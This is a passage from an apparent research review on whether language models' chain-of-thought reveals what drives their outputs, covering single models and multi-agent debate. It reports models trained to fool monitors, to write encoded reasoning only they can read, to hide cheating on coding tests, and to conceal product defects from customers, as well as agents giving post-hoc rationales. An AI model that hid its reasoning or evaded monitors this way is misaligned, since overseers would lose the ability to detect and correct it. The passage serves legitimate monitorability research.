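With 16 chains, the average score before division by length can't exceed ln 16, or 2.77 nats, however informative the reasoning is. In that sense, the score underestimates the true information. On the maths task, the estimates averaged −0.116 nats with the task reward alone and −0.160 with the monitor reward, but mutual information can't be negative. The average score can't be negative either if the outputs are drawn from the same probabilities that the formula uses, so the sampling probabilities probably differed from those in the formula. Three separate runs gave similar values, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Estimates like these may show a trend, but they shouldn't be used in the bound, especially as they concern the output rather than the property.

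A model could also raise its score by copying its output into its reasoning. On Lean, the complete output appeared in 53% of the chains after training with the information reward, compared with none after training that rewarded only faithful translations. But deleting the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on every task, so copying doesn't explain the results. The Lean model often seemed to be drafting its translation, and it sometimes corrected the draft.

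Anwar and colleagues then told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that the grader rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The model stated the answer at least twice in 55% of its chains, up from 4%, and its information estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064. They don't consider that difference meaningful, although it is an increase of about a quarter.

Private codes are a more serious problem. The formula uses the model's own probabilities, so text that only the model can decode can score as highly as plain English. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for solving equations while a monitor expected it to fail, and added the information reward. In one of the five runs, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out its steps clearly. In three, it partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by writing mistakes that it then ignored. In the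 fifth, it wrote heavily encoded text, and its information estimate was by far the highest. Its ability to solve the equations collapsed in that run, but a more capable model might be able to encode its text and still solve them. Calculating the score with the monitor's probabilities would discourage such codes, though Anwar and colleagues haven't tried it.

Training on the estimate may also make it a worse indicator of the monitor's accuracy. In the coding task, the two fell together when the model learned to fool the monitor, with a rank correlation of 0.93. When the estimate was part of the reward, the correlation was 0.35. Part of the drop may be because the monitor's accuracy stayed high and varied less.

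### Repairing damaged reasoning

A follow-up from October 2026, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues), uses the information reward in a separate stage of training, with no reward for doing the task. Differences among the most informative quarter of the chains no longer count, so training concentrates on the others. The method also adds a penalty if the model changes which outputs follow a given chain of thought, which discourages it from giving familiar words a private meaning.

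They tested this on three kinds of damage. The first came from training GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which had lowered a judge's rating of how complete and readable its reasoning was on GPQA from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new stage recovered 56% of that loss, or less than 0.2 points, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

The second model had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide it. This time the researchers reported how many cheats the monitor caught, which is more informative than its overall accuracy:

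| | Cheating | Cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward without the penalty | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with the penalty | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The third model had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects from customers and to keep that intention out of its reasoning. It denied the defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations before the new stage and in 24.5% after it. The monitor caught 39.5% of the denials before and 93.1% after.

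Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways such scores can improve. In revelation, the model behaves as before but its reasoning now shows what it is doing. In replacement, both the reasoning and the behaviour change. To find out which had happened in the coding task, they swapped chains of thought between the old and new models. The old model already tended to write correct code when given the new model's reasoning, so most of the gain in correct programs came from replacement. This is good for safety, but it doesn't mean the model learned to explain its earlier behaviour truthfully.

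They also used Du and colleagues' repeated-completion method to test whether the reasoning had more effect on the answer. On a set of ethical judgements, the share of chains with at least one consequential passage rose from 15% to 18%, and from 24% to 32% when the prompt contained a biasing cue. The confidence intervals overlap, and the chains were about twice as long, which gave them more chances to contain such a passage.

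### From prediction to cause

The bound compares two readers who both see the prompt, including any planted hint. Suppose a professor's opinion in the prompt makes a model argue for B and answer B every time. An ideal reader can predict B from the prompt alone, so the reasoning adds nothing to its prediction, whether or not it mentions the professor. The bound therefore can't detect the omission that the hint test is designed to find.

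Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, get closer to causes by comparing prompts with and without a hint. Suppose the hint raises the share of B answers from 20% to 50%. At least 30 of every 50 B answers, or 60%, then occurred because of the hint. A monitor reads the reasoning and reports the hint's influence in 70% of the B answers. Those reports might cover all the answers that the hint caused. Or they might cover all the 40% that would have occurred anyway, which leaves 30% to spread over the 60% that the hint caused. The monitor's detection rate for answers caused by the hint is therefore somewhere between 50% and 100%. In general, if t is the share of such answers that the monitor reports and R is the minimum share that the hint caused:

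```
(t + R − 1) ÷ R  ≤  detection rate  ≤  t ÷ R      (kept between 0 and 1)
```

The upper limit is a score that Guan and colleagues had proposed for monitorability, and they published equivalent bounds in the same month. Bürger and colleagues used the same ratio in their medical tasks, so their low scores for a patient's sex and age are, if anything, too high. High scores are less reliable. In one of Fu and colleagues' training experiments, a score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points while one based on the lower limit fell by 6.22.

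These bounds use probabilities rather than information, and they limit how well a monitor can detect an influence. Fu and colleagues say they study whether the reasoning provides evidence of an influence, not whether it is faithful.

Information about the output does reveal something about causes. Once the prompt is fixed, the only thing that can differ between runs of an ordinary language model is the text it has written so far. If different chains of thought lead to different outputs, the text must have affected the output. But the effect could come from a single word. A model that happens to begin with "Yes" may then argue for yes and answer yes, regardless of what the argument says.

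A lack of mutual information between the reasoning and the answer doesn't show that the answer is independent of the reasoning. Suppose two models always write the same correct steps for the triangle problem and always answer 30 cm, but one copies its answer from the last line and the other ignores the text. Their transcripts are identical, so any entropy or mutual information calculated from them is the same. No bound that depends on transcripts alone can therefore limit how much an answer depends on its reasoning. Shin's statement that research on single models lacks an information-theoretic bound remains true of causal faithfulness, but it is too broad because a bound now exists for what a reader can predict.

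## Why single-agent measures do not carry over directly to groups

Shin also says that nobody has extended the research on single models to groups. This claim comes from Shin's May 2026 survey, which covers 132 works published from 2017 to 2026 and divides them into eight lines of research.

Shin also sorted the works by whether they study one agent or several, and by whether they measure the final outcome or the reasoning process. The quadrant for the reasoning process of groups was empty. But a work had to provide a metric, an algorithm and a theorem to qualify, so a careful experiment on how agents affect one another's reasoning would not have counted. At least one placement is odd, since a study of debate appears among the 15 works listed under single-agent faithfulness. Shin's proposed score for groups measures grounding, so it doesn't extend the single-agent tests. The following sections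 test the claim against research published by late 2026.

The extension is difficult because the single-agent tests rely on assumptions that fail in a group.

### Three questions that coincide for one model

When one model answers one question, its chain of thought is the reasoning behind the output, the text the model reads before it answers, and the full record available to an overseer. In a group, these are different texts:

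```
A's private reasoning ──► A's message ──► B's decision ──► group's output
```

That leaves three questions:

- Does A's private reasoning explain A's message?
- Does A's message explain B's decision?
- Does the transcript of all the messages explain the group's output?

Suppose three agents have to decide whether a clinical trial supports a new drug, and only A can see a note with an instruction to vote no. A writes in its private reasoning that it will follow the instruction. It then sends the others a message objecting that the trial had only 12 patients, and this objection persuades them to vote no. A's private reasoning explains its message, and the message explains the other votes. But the transcript of the messages doesn't explain the result, because it leaves out the note.

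If a group decides by majority, the final votes determine the result, whatever reasons the agents gave. The group's transcript is therefore sufficient, in the sense defined earlier, almost by construction, so checking that it determines the output is not enough to establish faithfulness.

Testing the step from reasoning to conclusion separately from the step from conclusion to action helps to locate a failure. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) tested both steps for agents playing simulated poker, with a reference action for every decision. Most of the failures occurred between the reasoning and the conclusion. In about a third of Claude Haiku's interpretable errors, the agent estimated the inputs correctly, restated its own rule, and then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule.

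Tracing a mistake to an agent is a different task from measuring whether the agent's stated reasoning is faithful. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) logged the answers of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. If the planner is right but the executor and the critic are wrong, the method attributes the error to the executor. If all three are wrong, it attributes the error to the planner, even if the critic would have made the same mistake alone. The method uses only the answers and the answer key, so its results would be the same if every agent had made up its reasons.

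### Hints, edits and probes in a group

A researcher can test whether agent A's private reasoning reveals what changed its message by planting a hint in A's prompt and scoring the reasoning as for a single model. The researcher can also treat A's message as the hint, and check whether it changes agent B's decision and whether B's reasoning cites it as a reason.

In the second version, we can no longer safely assume that the hint caused the switch, even after correcting for chance. B reads A's message but also gets another turn to think about the question, and some agents change their answers for that reason alone. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) and *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) therefore include a comparison in which agents reconsider without seeing their peers' messages. Suppose 30% of agents change their answer after reading their peers' messages, and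 12% change it when they only reconsider. Up to 12 of every 30 changes might then have happened anyway, and if B doesn't credit A in one of those cases, its reasoning may be accurate.

A hint can also influence agents that never see it. In the drug example, the other agents never saw the note, so their reasoning couldn't mention it. A low acknowledgement rate for those agents would not indicate whether their own reasoning was faithful.

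Editing tests carry over most easily to the link between a message and the receiver's decision. The researcher changes the message, keeps the rest of the receiver's input fixed, and checks whether the decision changes. But when researchers edit a chain of thought, they assume that the same model wrote the text and reads it. With messages, the stated author also matters. Batra and colleagues found that identical text influenced the receiver more when the prompt presented it as the receiver's own earlier response.

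To learn how an edit affects the group's output, a researcher has to rerun the later agents so that they can respond to it. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points out that each rerun can rewrite the context that later agents read. A rerun also makes every random choice after the edit again, possibly with a different result. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) shows that this can make an irrelevant early step seem to matter, because rerunning from that step gives the one that mattered another chance to turn out differently. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a rerun still changes the outcome.

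Probes read one agent's activations, so they are most useful for testing whether that agent's private reasoning explains its message. If agent B has read agent A's argument and a probe can predict B's answer before B starts to reason, A's argument may already have persuaded B. B's own reasoning may then be post-hoc, but the decision still depended on A's written reasoning. The early-answering test has the same ambiguity. Batra and colleagues used it to show that agents had often changed their answers after reading their peers' messages but before writing anything themselves.

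Each agent also has its own activations, with no single set for the whole group, and the group's output depends on the rule that combines the agents' votes. An agent's vote may not reflect everything its activations represent. In three of the four models in *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents that gave in to the majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. Even a perfect reading of every agent's premises might therefore fail to predict how the group votes.

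### When no single message matters

Suppose all three agents in the drug example vote no and the majority decides. If a researcher reverses any one vote by altering the message behind it, the result is still no, by two votes to one. Reversing two votes this way changes the result to yes. Editing one message at a time would therefore suggest that no message influenced the result, even though together they determined it.

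Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss the same problem in an election won by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, yet it would be odd to say that nobody caused it. They define a voter's degree of responsibility as:

```
responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)
```

Here N is the smallest number of other changes needed before this vote becomes decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the group of three, one other agent would have to switch, so each agent's responsibility is 1/2. The three agents' values add up to 1.5, so these numbers aren't shares of the result.

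The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides credit for the result among the agents. To compute it, we reverse all three votes and then restore them one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the vote that changes the result gets the credit. With three equal votes, the second one restored always changes the result, and each agent comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

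Equal shares can hide an important difference, however. Take two messages that affect a decision in one of two ways:

| | Altering one message | Altering both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either message is enough | No change | Result reverses | 1/2 |
| Both messages are needed | Result reverses | Result reverses | 1/2 |

*MeClear* (2026) proves in general that when any one of several items is enough, as in the top row, removing them one at a time shows no effect, while the Shapley value splits the effect equally among them. The proof is about one agent's memories, but the same arithmetic applies to messages. Shah gets the same equal split when a failure happens only if two steps both go wrong. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) similarly points out that two identical models each get positive credit, although the system could do without either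 one. A researcher can tell the two rows apart by reporting both single edits and Shapley values, but not from either measure alone.

Redundancy doesn't invalidate every test. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ranking agents: removing them one at a time and calculating Shapley values. The rankings usually agreed fairly well, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on how the researchers changed the agents, and removing agents one at a time used far fewer tokens. Agreement was more stable when the group had an indispensable member, such as the only agent that wrote code. But in an office-work system where two agents had the same role, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.50, and most agents seemed to have almost no importance when removed individually. Debates between copies of one model are probably closer to this case, because the agents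 are interchangeable.

### The cost of testing combinations

If five agents each send one message in each of four rounds, they send 20 messages. The number of possible tests grows quickly:

- 20 edits to a single message
- 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 edits to a pair
- 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 edits if every combination counts.

Each edit also requires regenerating the later messages. If every agent reads all the messages from the previous round, an edit in the first round requires 15 new messages, one in the second 10, one in the third 5, and one in the last none. The 20 single edits therefore require 5 × (15 + 10 + 5 + 0) = 150 new messages.

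Each edit needs more than one rerun because a model can respond differently to the same input. Shah notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. If the group is about equally likely to say yes or no, a researcher needs roughly 200 runs of each version to measure a shift to within 10 percentage points. The single edits alone would then require about 30,000 new messages for one question. Testing every combination of edits once, at one second each, would take 12 days. Averaging over many questions reduces the number of reruns per question, but the result describes the group's general behaviour and can't explain a particular decision.

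*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found only one method that estimates an individual message's effect by replacing or removing it. That method, from *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), goes back to a point in the record, substitutes another message, and reruns everything after it. But it changes one message at a time, so three redundant final votes would each still get no credit.

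Asking a language model to predict how a group would do without certain agents takes less work than running the reduced group, but the predictions are unreliable. When Lu and colleagues tested this on a planning task, the predictions disagreed with real runs in 30–52% of cases. Most of the errors were predictions of success where the reduced group failed.

Jiang and colleagues instead have a model map how ideas pass between agents in a single transcript, then calculate each agent's share from that map. For three agents answering medical questions, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every subset and ranked the agents similarly. The reduction could be much larger for larger groups. But the method has a basic weakness as a test of faithfulness, because it takes the transcript as evidence of what influenced what. In the drug example, it would trace the result to the objection about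 12 patients and miss the note.

### What a group measure has to specify

Lu and colleagues argue that an agent's importance has no single value, because it depends on how researchers change the agent, which combinations they test and what behaviour they measure. A measure of faithfulness for groups needs similar detail. It should state:

- whose reasoning it assesses, and whether that means private text, one message or the whole transcript
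- which output the reasoning should explain, such as one agent's vote or the group's decision
- which messages the researcher changes, alone or together, and which stay fixed
- which agents respond again after the change, and how many times.

An experiment that changes one agent's message can give opposite results depending on whether the other agents' later messages are kept or rerun. Suppose A writes in the first round that the perimeter of the triangle from earlier is 30 cm, and B and C repeat this in the second round. The researcher then changes A's message to 32 cm. If the researcher keeps B's and C's original messages, the agents still read 30 cm twice before the third round and will probably keep that answer. If B and C respond again, they may repeat 32 cm, and the group may settle on it. Keeping their messages isolates the direct effect of A's message on later rounds, while rerunning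 them also captures its effect through B and C.

Private reasoning makes the rerun harder. Chen, Sun and colleagues show that their method is exact, apart from sampling error, only if the record includes everything that affects what happens next. If A remembers its private calculation of 30 cm but the researcher has changed its message to 32 cm, A may contradict the message in the next round. Leaving A's private reasoning out of the rerun may also change the outcome. Removing A avoids the contradiction, but it measures the effect of having A in the group rather than the effect of what A wrote.

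Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, give an example of a well-specified test. One agent proposes an answer with a rationale, and another verifies it. They changed the rationale while keeping the evidence, the proposed answer and the verifier's role fixed, then reran only the verifier. They recorded the verifier's final answer separately from its judgement of whether the evidence supported that answer. This mattered because false rationales changed the judgement more often than they changed the final answer. They also reran the unaltered version to see how much the verifier's output varied between identical runs. This design tests how a message affects its receiver, but it can't show whether the rationale explains how the first agent reached its answer. Zhang and Wu say they don't treat the rationale as a trace of that agent's hidden reasoning.

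## Experiments that change what one agent tells another

Zhang and Wu ran their test on 400 questions that require facts from several passages, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash both proposing and verifying the answers. The verifier received either no rationale or one of four versions: the original, a harmless paraphrase, a version with one key fact replaced, or a version that implied a different answer.

### False rationales and the agents that check them

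A neutral prompt asked the verifier only whether the evidence supported the answer. Another prompt also told it to check the rationale. The table shows how often the verifier's judgement and final answer differed from those it gave with the original rationale, as a range over three sets of questions:

| Change to the rationale | Judgement, neutral prompt | Judgement, checking prompt | Final answer, checking prompt |
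|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 0–2.5% | 1–4% | 0–1% |
| One key fact replaced | 10–17.5% | 34–55% | 2–15% |
| Rewritten to imply another answer | 14–22% | 35–51% | 9–30% |

When Zhang and Wu repeated the unaltered version, the judgement changed in 1.5% of cases, so the paraphrases had little effect beyond noise. Accuracy with the original rationale was within one percentage point of accuracy with no rationale, and in this set-up the rationale mattered mainly when it was false.

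A changed judgement isn't always a mistake. One altered rationale described Fiorello La Guardia as mayor of Chicago instead of New York, and the verifier rejected an answer that was still correct. The rejection was a mistake if the verifier was judging only the answer, but not if it was judging the answer and rationale together. To find out which it was doing, Zhang and Wu had it judge answers and rationales separately on 100 questions. When one fact in the rationale was false, it accepted 90% of the answers, 12% of the rationales, and 12% of the outputs as a whole.

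When asked for a single judgement, the verifier accepted 66 of the 100 outputs that contained a replaced fact. When asked about the rationale separately, it found fault with 54 of those 66, so it could often detect the error even though its single judgement didn't reflect it.

Zhang and Wu also checked 48 of the corrupted rationales by hand and confirmed that 42 were corrupted as intended. In 13 of those 42 cases, the verifier rejected a correct answer because of the rationale, and in 16 it accepted the output despite the error. A second annotator, who couldn't see the verifier's judgements, reviewed 10 corrupted outputs that the verifier had accepted and agreed with it on only one. These samples are small, but they show that the verifier accepted some rationales that a careful reader would not.

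The effect depends heavily on which model does the verifying. On the same 100 questions, corrupted rationales changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's judgement in 34–35% of cases, Qwen3.7-Plus's in 75–77% and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 28%. They changed the judgement of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in only 2–8%. R1 may have worked out for itself whether the evidence supported the answer, though the experiment can't confirm this. Because its judgement rarely changed, false rationales seldom misled it, but its judgement was also a poor way to detect them.

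### Why the comparison needs agents without peers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* measures how often agents in a debate change their answers simply because they get another turn to think. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The researchers followed up 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 pairs of agent and question. For each pair, they ran three separate second rounds, all starting from the same first answer:

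| What the agent saw in the second round | Answers changed | Accuracy of individual answers | Accuracy of the majority vote, all 4,900 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own first answer | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| Its own answer and its peers' answers | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| The same, with its peers' reasoning | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% |

Of the 2,436 answers that changed when the agent saw its peers' answers, more than half (1,342) also changed when it saw none. Someone who ran only the debate might attribute all the changes to the peers.

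Subtracting one percentage from the other isn't a good correction either, because peers can also keep an agent from changing its answer. The agent changed 1,094 answers only when it saw its peers' answers and 581 only when it didn't. Subtraction leaves a difference of 513 answers, or about 10 points. With Qwen3-Plus, peers prevented more changes than they caused. It changed 74% of its answers when it reconsidered alone and 48% when it saw its peers' answers, so subtraction would give an influence of −26 points.

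The researchers instead counted cases of what they call strict conformity, in which an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopted a peer's answer when it saw one. This happened with 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 answers that agents kept when alone. Some of these cases are probably due to chance. Even at temperature 0, repeated identical calls on another set of questions gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons, so an agent that kept its answer in one solitary run might have changed it in the next. A second run without peers would show how often this happens.

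The wording of the control also affects how many answers change. On that other set, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A control worded more gently than the debate would therefore make the peers look more influential than they are.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, reduced this noise by selecting questions that a model had answered correctly from its own evidence in at least two of three runs. They then showed the model another agent's message. Across 25 combinations of model and benchmark, models abandoned 297 of 2,667 correct answers (11.1%), and the rate reached 32% in the worst combination. In 77 of the 82 cases they examined, the new answer was the wrong answer given in the message.

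Reconsidering alone explains little of this. On a set of database queries, GPT-4o mini lost 17 correct answers when it received the message, and 2 when it made the same number of calls without it. The contrast with the 37% in the GPT-4o study is understandable, because that study used only questions on which the agents disagreed, and their answers to those questions were less stable.

Influencing individual agents may not improve the group's decision. In the GPT-4o study, individual answers were more accurate when agents read their peers' reasoning than when they reconsidered alone, but the majority vote was equally accurate in both cases. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens.

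### Answers that change before the receiver writes

Batra and colleagues adapted the early-answering test, which cuts a model's reasoning short, to find out when a receiver changes its answer. In a debate, the test works like this:

1. Three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's responses, and answer again over several rounds.
2. Keep the responses in which an agent changed its answer.
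3. Delete the agent's new reasoning but leave the peers' messages in place, and make the agent choose an option immediately.
4. Check whether it chooses the answer that it went on to write.

They did the same for agents that reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing their peers. These are the shares of changed answers that the agent already gave before writing anything:

| Model | After reading peers | After reconsidering alone | Average difference on the same questions |
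|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 40.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 15.6 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 points |

In about half to two thirds of the changes that followed a debate message, then, the agent already favoured its new answer when it began to write. The reasoning it went on to write was probably a justification of that choice, though it reads like an account of how the agent was persuaded. In the other cases, the agent's reasoning may have contributed to the change.

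The test could mislead if many agents initially favoured a peer's answer and then reasoned their way back to their own, because they would not appear among the changed answers. But agents that kept their answers gave the same answer 97–99% of the time when forced to choose immediately. If 10 of 100 Qwen agents changed their answers, six or seven of them would have favoured the new answer before writing, while only about one of the other 90 would have favoured a different answer and then returned to its own.

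Batra and colleagues also tested whether the result depends on having some text before the answer. The difference between Qwen agents with and without peers was still 47 points when they put a repeated neutral sentence there, but it fell to 4.6 points when they inserted the model's reasoning about an unrelated question. They conclude that arbitrary reasoning doesn't preserve the effect.

Most of that fall, however, came from the agents without peers, whose rate rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. The rate for agents with peers fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%. Unrelated reasoning may weaken an agent's preference for its previous answer. The test includes only agents that eventually gave up that answer, so anything that weakens the preference early will produce more matches.

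The messages also made the agents' errors less independent. Batra and colleagues express this as the number of independent voters that a group of three is worth:

```
effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)
```

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness on the same question. If ρ is 0, the group is worth three voters, and if it is 0.9, the group is worth 1.07. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, groups were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when agents reconsidered alone. Three agents may therefore give different-looking explanations for what is close to a single judgement.

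### Which part of a message has the effect

The sender's reasoning may affect the receiver's decision even if the receiver's own reasoning comes too late to do so. Batra and colleagues removed either the reasoning or the final answer line from the peers' responses and measured the odds of the receiver choosing the peer's answer over its own previous one. On Qwen, the final answers alone multiplied these odds by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone by about 3.7. The reasoning also had more effect than the answer on Gemma. But the answer often appears in the reasoning before the final line, so it may account for part of the reasoning's larger effect.

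Gong and colleagues reversed the conclusion of a message while keeping its format and citations. Corrupting a correct conclusion lowered the receiver's accuracy in all 11 combinations they tested, and correcting a wrong one raised it. In a stricter version, they changed only the final answer and one sentence that stated the conclusion, leaving the rest of the message to argue for the original answer. The change had a statistically significant effect in four of nine combinations, so some receivers will follow a conclusion that the message's argument doesn't support.

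*Not All Flips Are Conformity* also tests how the presentation of a wrong answer affects its adoption. In 500 selected cases, the researchers told a model that its previous answer was the correct one, then showed it a message from a peer with a particular wrong answer:

| Message | GPT-4o adopts the wrong answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
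| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With generic text that would fit any question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible false argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with a specific argument. GPT-4o adopted it more often when it came with generic text than when it was stated alone, while DeepSeek adopted it less often. The specific arguments were longer than the generic text, so length may account for some of the difference between their effects.

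The rates for GPT-4o are too high to represent ordinary debates. The researchers chose cases where it seemed susceptible, and they often assigned it a previous answer that it had not given. In 193 of the 500 cases, GPT-4o had originally chosen the wrong answer that the peer now proposed, so some of the apparent adoption may be GPT-4o returning to its original answer.

How a prompt describes the sender can matter as much as the message itself. Batra and colleagues described a peer as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with either a strong or a poor record on similar questions. The record affected all three models' preferences more than the status did. Gong and colleagues, however, found no clear difference between labelling a message as a teammate's output, labelling it as unverified tool output and giving no source. Those labels give little information about how often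 the source is right. A receiver that was swayed by a peer's record but cites only the peer's argument gives an incomplete explanation, just as a model does when its reasoning omits a hint that it used.

Some debates hardly change the models' answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models including GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling debate 50 opinion questions in pairs and threes. In the pairs, models changed their chosen option in only 4.1–5.2% of turns. When Qian privately instructed one model to oppose its partner, the partner changed its option 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

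A message can still weaken a position without changing the answer. Qian showed a model either the peer's real argument or neutral filler of similar length, then had it rate its own earlier position from 1 to 7. In exchanges where both members leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's barely changed. Recording only the chosen options would have missed the effect on Qwen, just as recording only the final answers in Zhang and Wu's experiment would have missed most of the effect on the verifier.

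### Replacing a message with one from another example

Some systems let agents exchange internal activations instead of text. Researchers can't insert a false sentence into such a message, but they can replace the whole message. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, did this in July 2026 with two Qwen3 models. They kept the receiver's own input fixed and gave it one of four things: no message, the sender's real message, a message the sender had produced for a different question, or a message the receiver had generated itself with the same amount of computation. They define five measures:

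| Measure | What it compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and a fact about the sender, such as whether its answer is right | Whether the message contains information about the sender |
| Positive listening | Real message and no message | Whether having a message changes the receiver's predictions |
| Causal influence of communication | Real message and another question's message | Whether the receiver's predictions depend on which message it gets |
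| Content-attributable gain | The same two messages | Whether content about the current question improves accuracy |
| Self-substitution gap | Real message and self-generated message | Whether a separate agent improves accuracy |

Comparing the real message with no message mixes two effects. The receiver gets information about the question, but it also gets extra input in an unusual form, which could help or disrupt it whatever the content. A message from another question has the same form and roughly the same length, so comparing it with no message estimates the second effect:

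```
effect of the real message = effect of another question's message
                             + content-attributable gain
```

Suppose Qwen3-4B gets 80% of school maths questions right without a message. Zhang and Emu's results imply that it would get 73.83% right with a message from another question and 79% with the real one. The real message seems to do almost nothing, because a loss of 6.17 points from receiving a message slightly outweighs a gain of 5.17 points from its content. The full results for two sets of maths problems, in percentage points, were:

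| Model and questions | Effect of the real message | Effect of another question's message | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

For Qwen3-8B on the harder MATH-500 problems, most of the 10-point improvement remained when the message was about a different question, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the agents were sharing useful findings. The samples had only 40 to 100 questions, and the confidence interval for the 1.88-point gain from the message's content included zero.

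A message from another question may mislead the receiver, though, if it carries numbers from the wrong problem. Some of the 6.17-point loss could then come from this wrong content instead of the mere presence of a message, and some of the 5.17-point gain could come from removing it. Neutral filler avoids this problem in text messages. Random activations have no misleading content either, but they could disrupt the receiver because they don't resemble any real message.

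Useful content doesn't have to come from another agent. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B was more accurate with the real message than with one written for another question, but 2 points less accurate than with a message it had generated itself (a difference that could be chance). On MATH-500, however, Qwen3-8B was 10 points more accurate with a separate sender's message than with its own. Some messages changed the receiver's first predicted word a great deal without improving its accuracy, so a large change in prediction doesn't imply a benefit.

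### What the receiver's reaction leaves out

A message can strongly affect its receiver even if it contains nothing true about how the sender reached its answer. GPT-5.4 wrote the specific false arguments that persuaded GPT-4o 87% of the time. The researchers had supplied the wrong answers it argued for, and no debating agent had reached those answers by that reasoning.

Post-hoc rationales also occur in ordinary simulations. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), agents chose an action and gave a rationale that others could read. The software sampled the action separately, so the two sometimes conflicted. When they did, the software discarded the rationale and had the model write a new one to fit the action. This happened in 11% of 92,874 decisions by honest agents whose rationales were visible to others, so about 10,000 rationales were written after the action had been chosen.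 Editing such a rationale and rerunning the agent that read it would show how much the rationale influenced that agent, but not that it was post-hoc.

*Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) traces a message's effect further, into the receiver's activations, but this is still evidence about the receiver. Of Zhang and Emu's five measures, only positive signalling concerns the sender, and they report no results for it. Even with a strong result, a message could reveal whether the sender's answer is right without describing how the sender reached it.

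*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer by changing the sender's input. The receiver needs a code that only the sender can see, and the researchers replace that code while leaving the receiver's own input unchanged. If the receiver's answer follows the new code, the message must have carried it. This shows where the information came from, which editing the message cannot do. The method works because the task has a single relevant fact, and it still doesn't test an explanation of how the sender reasoned.

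In the earlier drug-trial example, editing agent A's objection about the 12 patients would show that the objection changed the other agents' votes. To learn why A raised it, a researcher would have to remove the private note telling A to vote no, let A write again, and see whether the objection disappeared.

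## Comparisons of agents' private reasoning, public statements and internal states

In the drug-trial example, anyone who could read agent A's private reasoning would have learned about the note without rerunning anything. Researchers have used this kind of access in several experiments on groups. They give each agent a private place to write, then record what it writes there, what it tells the others and what it does. If the private plan matches the action but the announcement doesn't, the announcement was false and the plan described what the agent was about to do. If the plan matches the announcement but the action doesn't, the agent may have changed its mind after hearing from the others, or the plan may never have reflected how it makes its choices.

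### Plans, announcements and actions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six classic games from economics, for ten rounds each. In the diner's dilemma, for example, the players split a restaurant bill. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish, but if everyone does so they earn 2 points each, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap one. A round has three stages:

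1. Each agent privately writes down the action it intends to take and what it will announce.
2. The agents announce their actions in turn, and each sees the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and chooses its real action.

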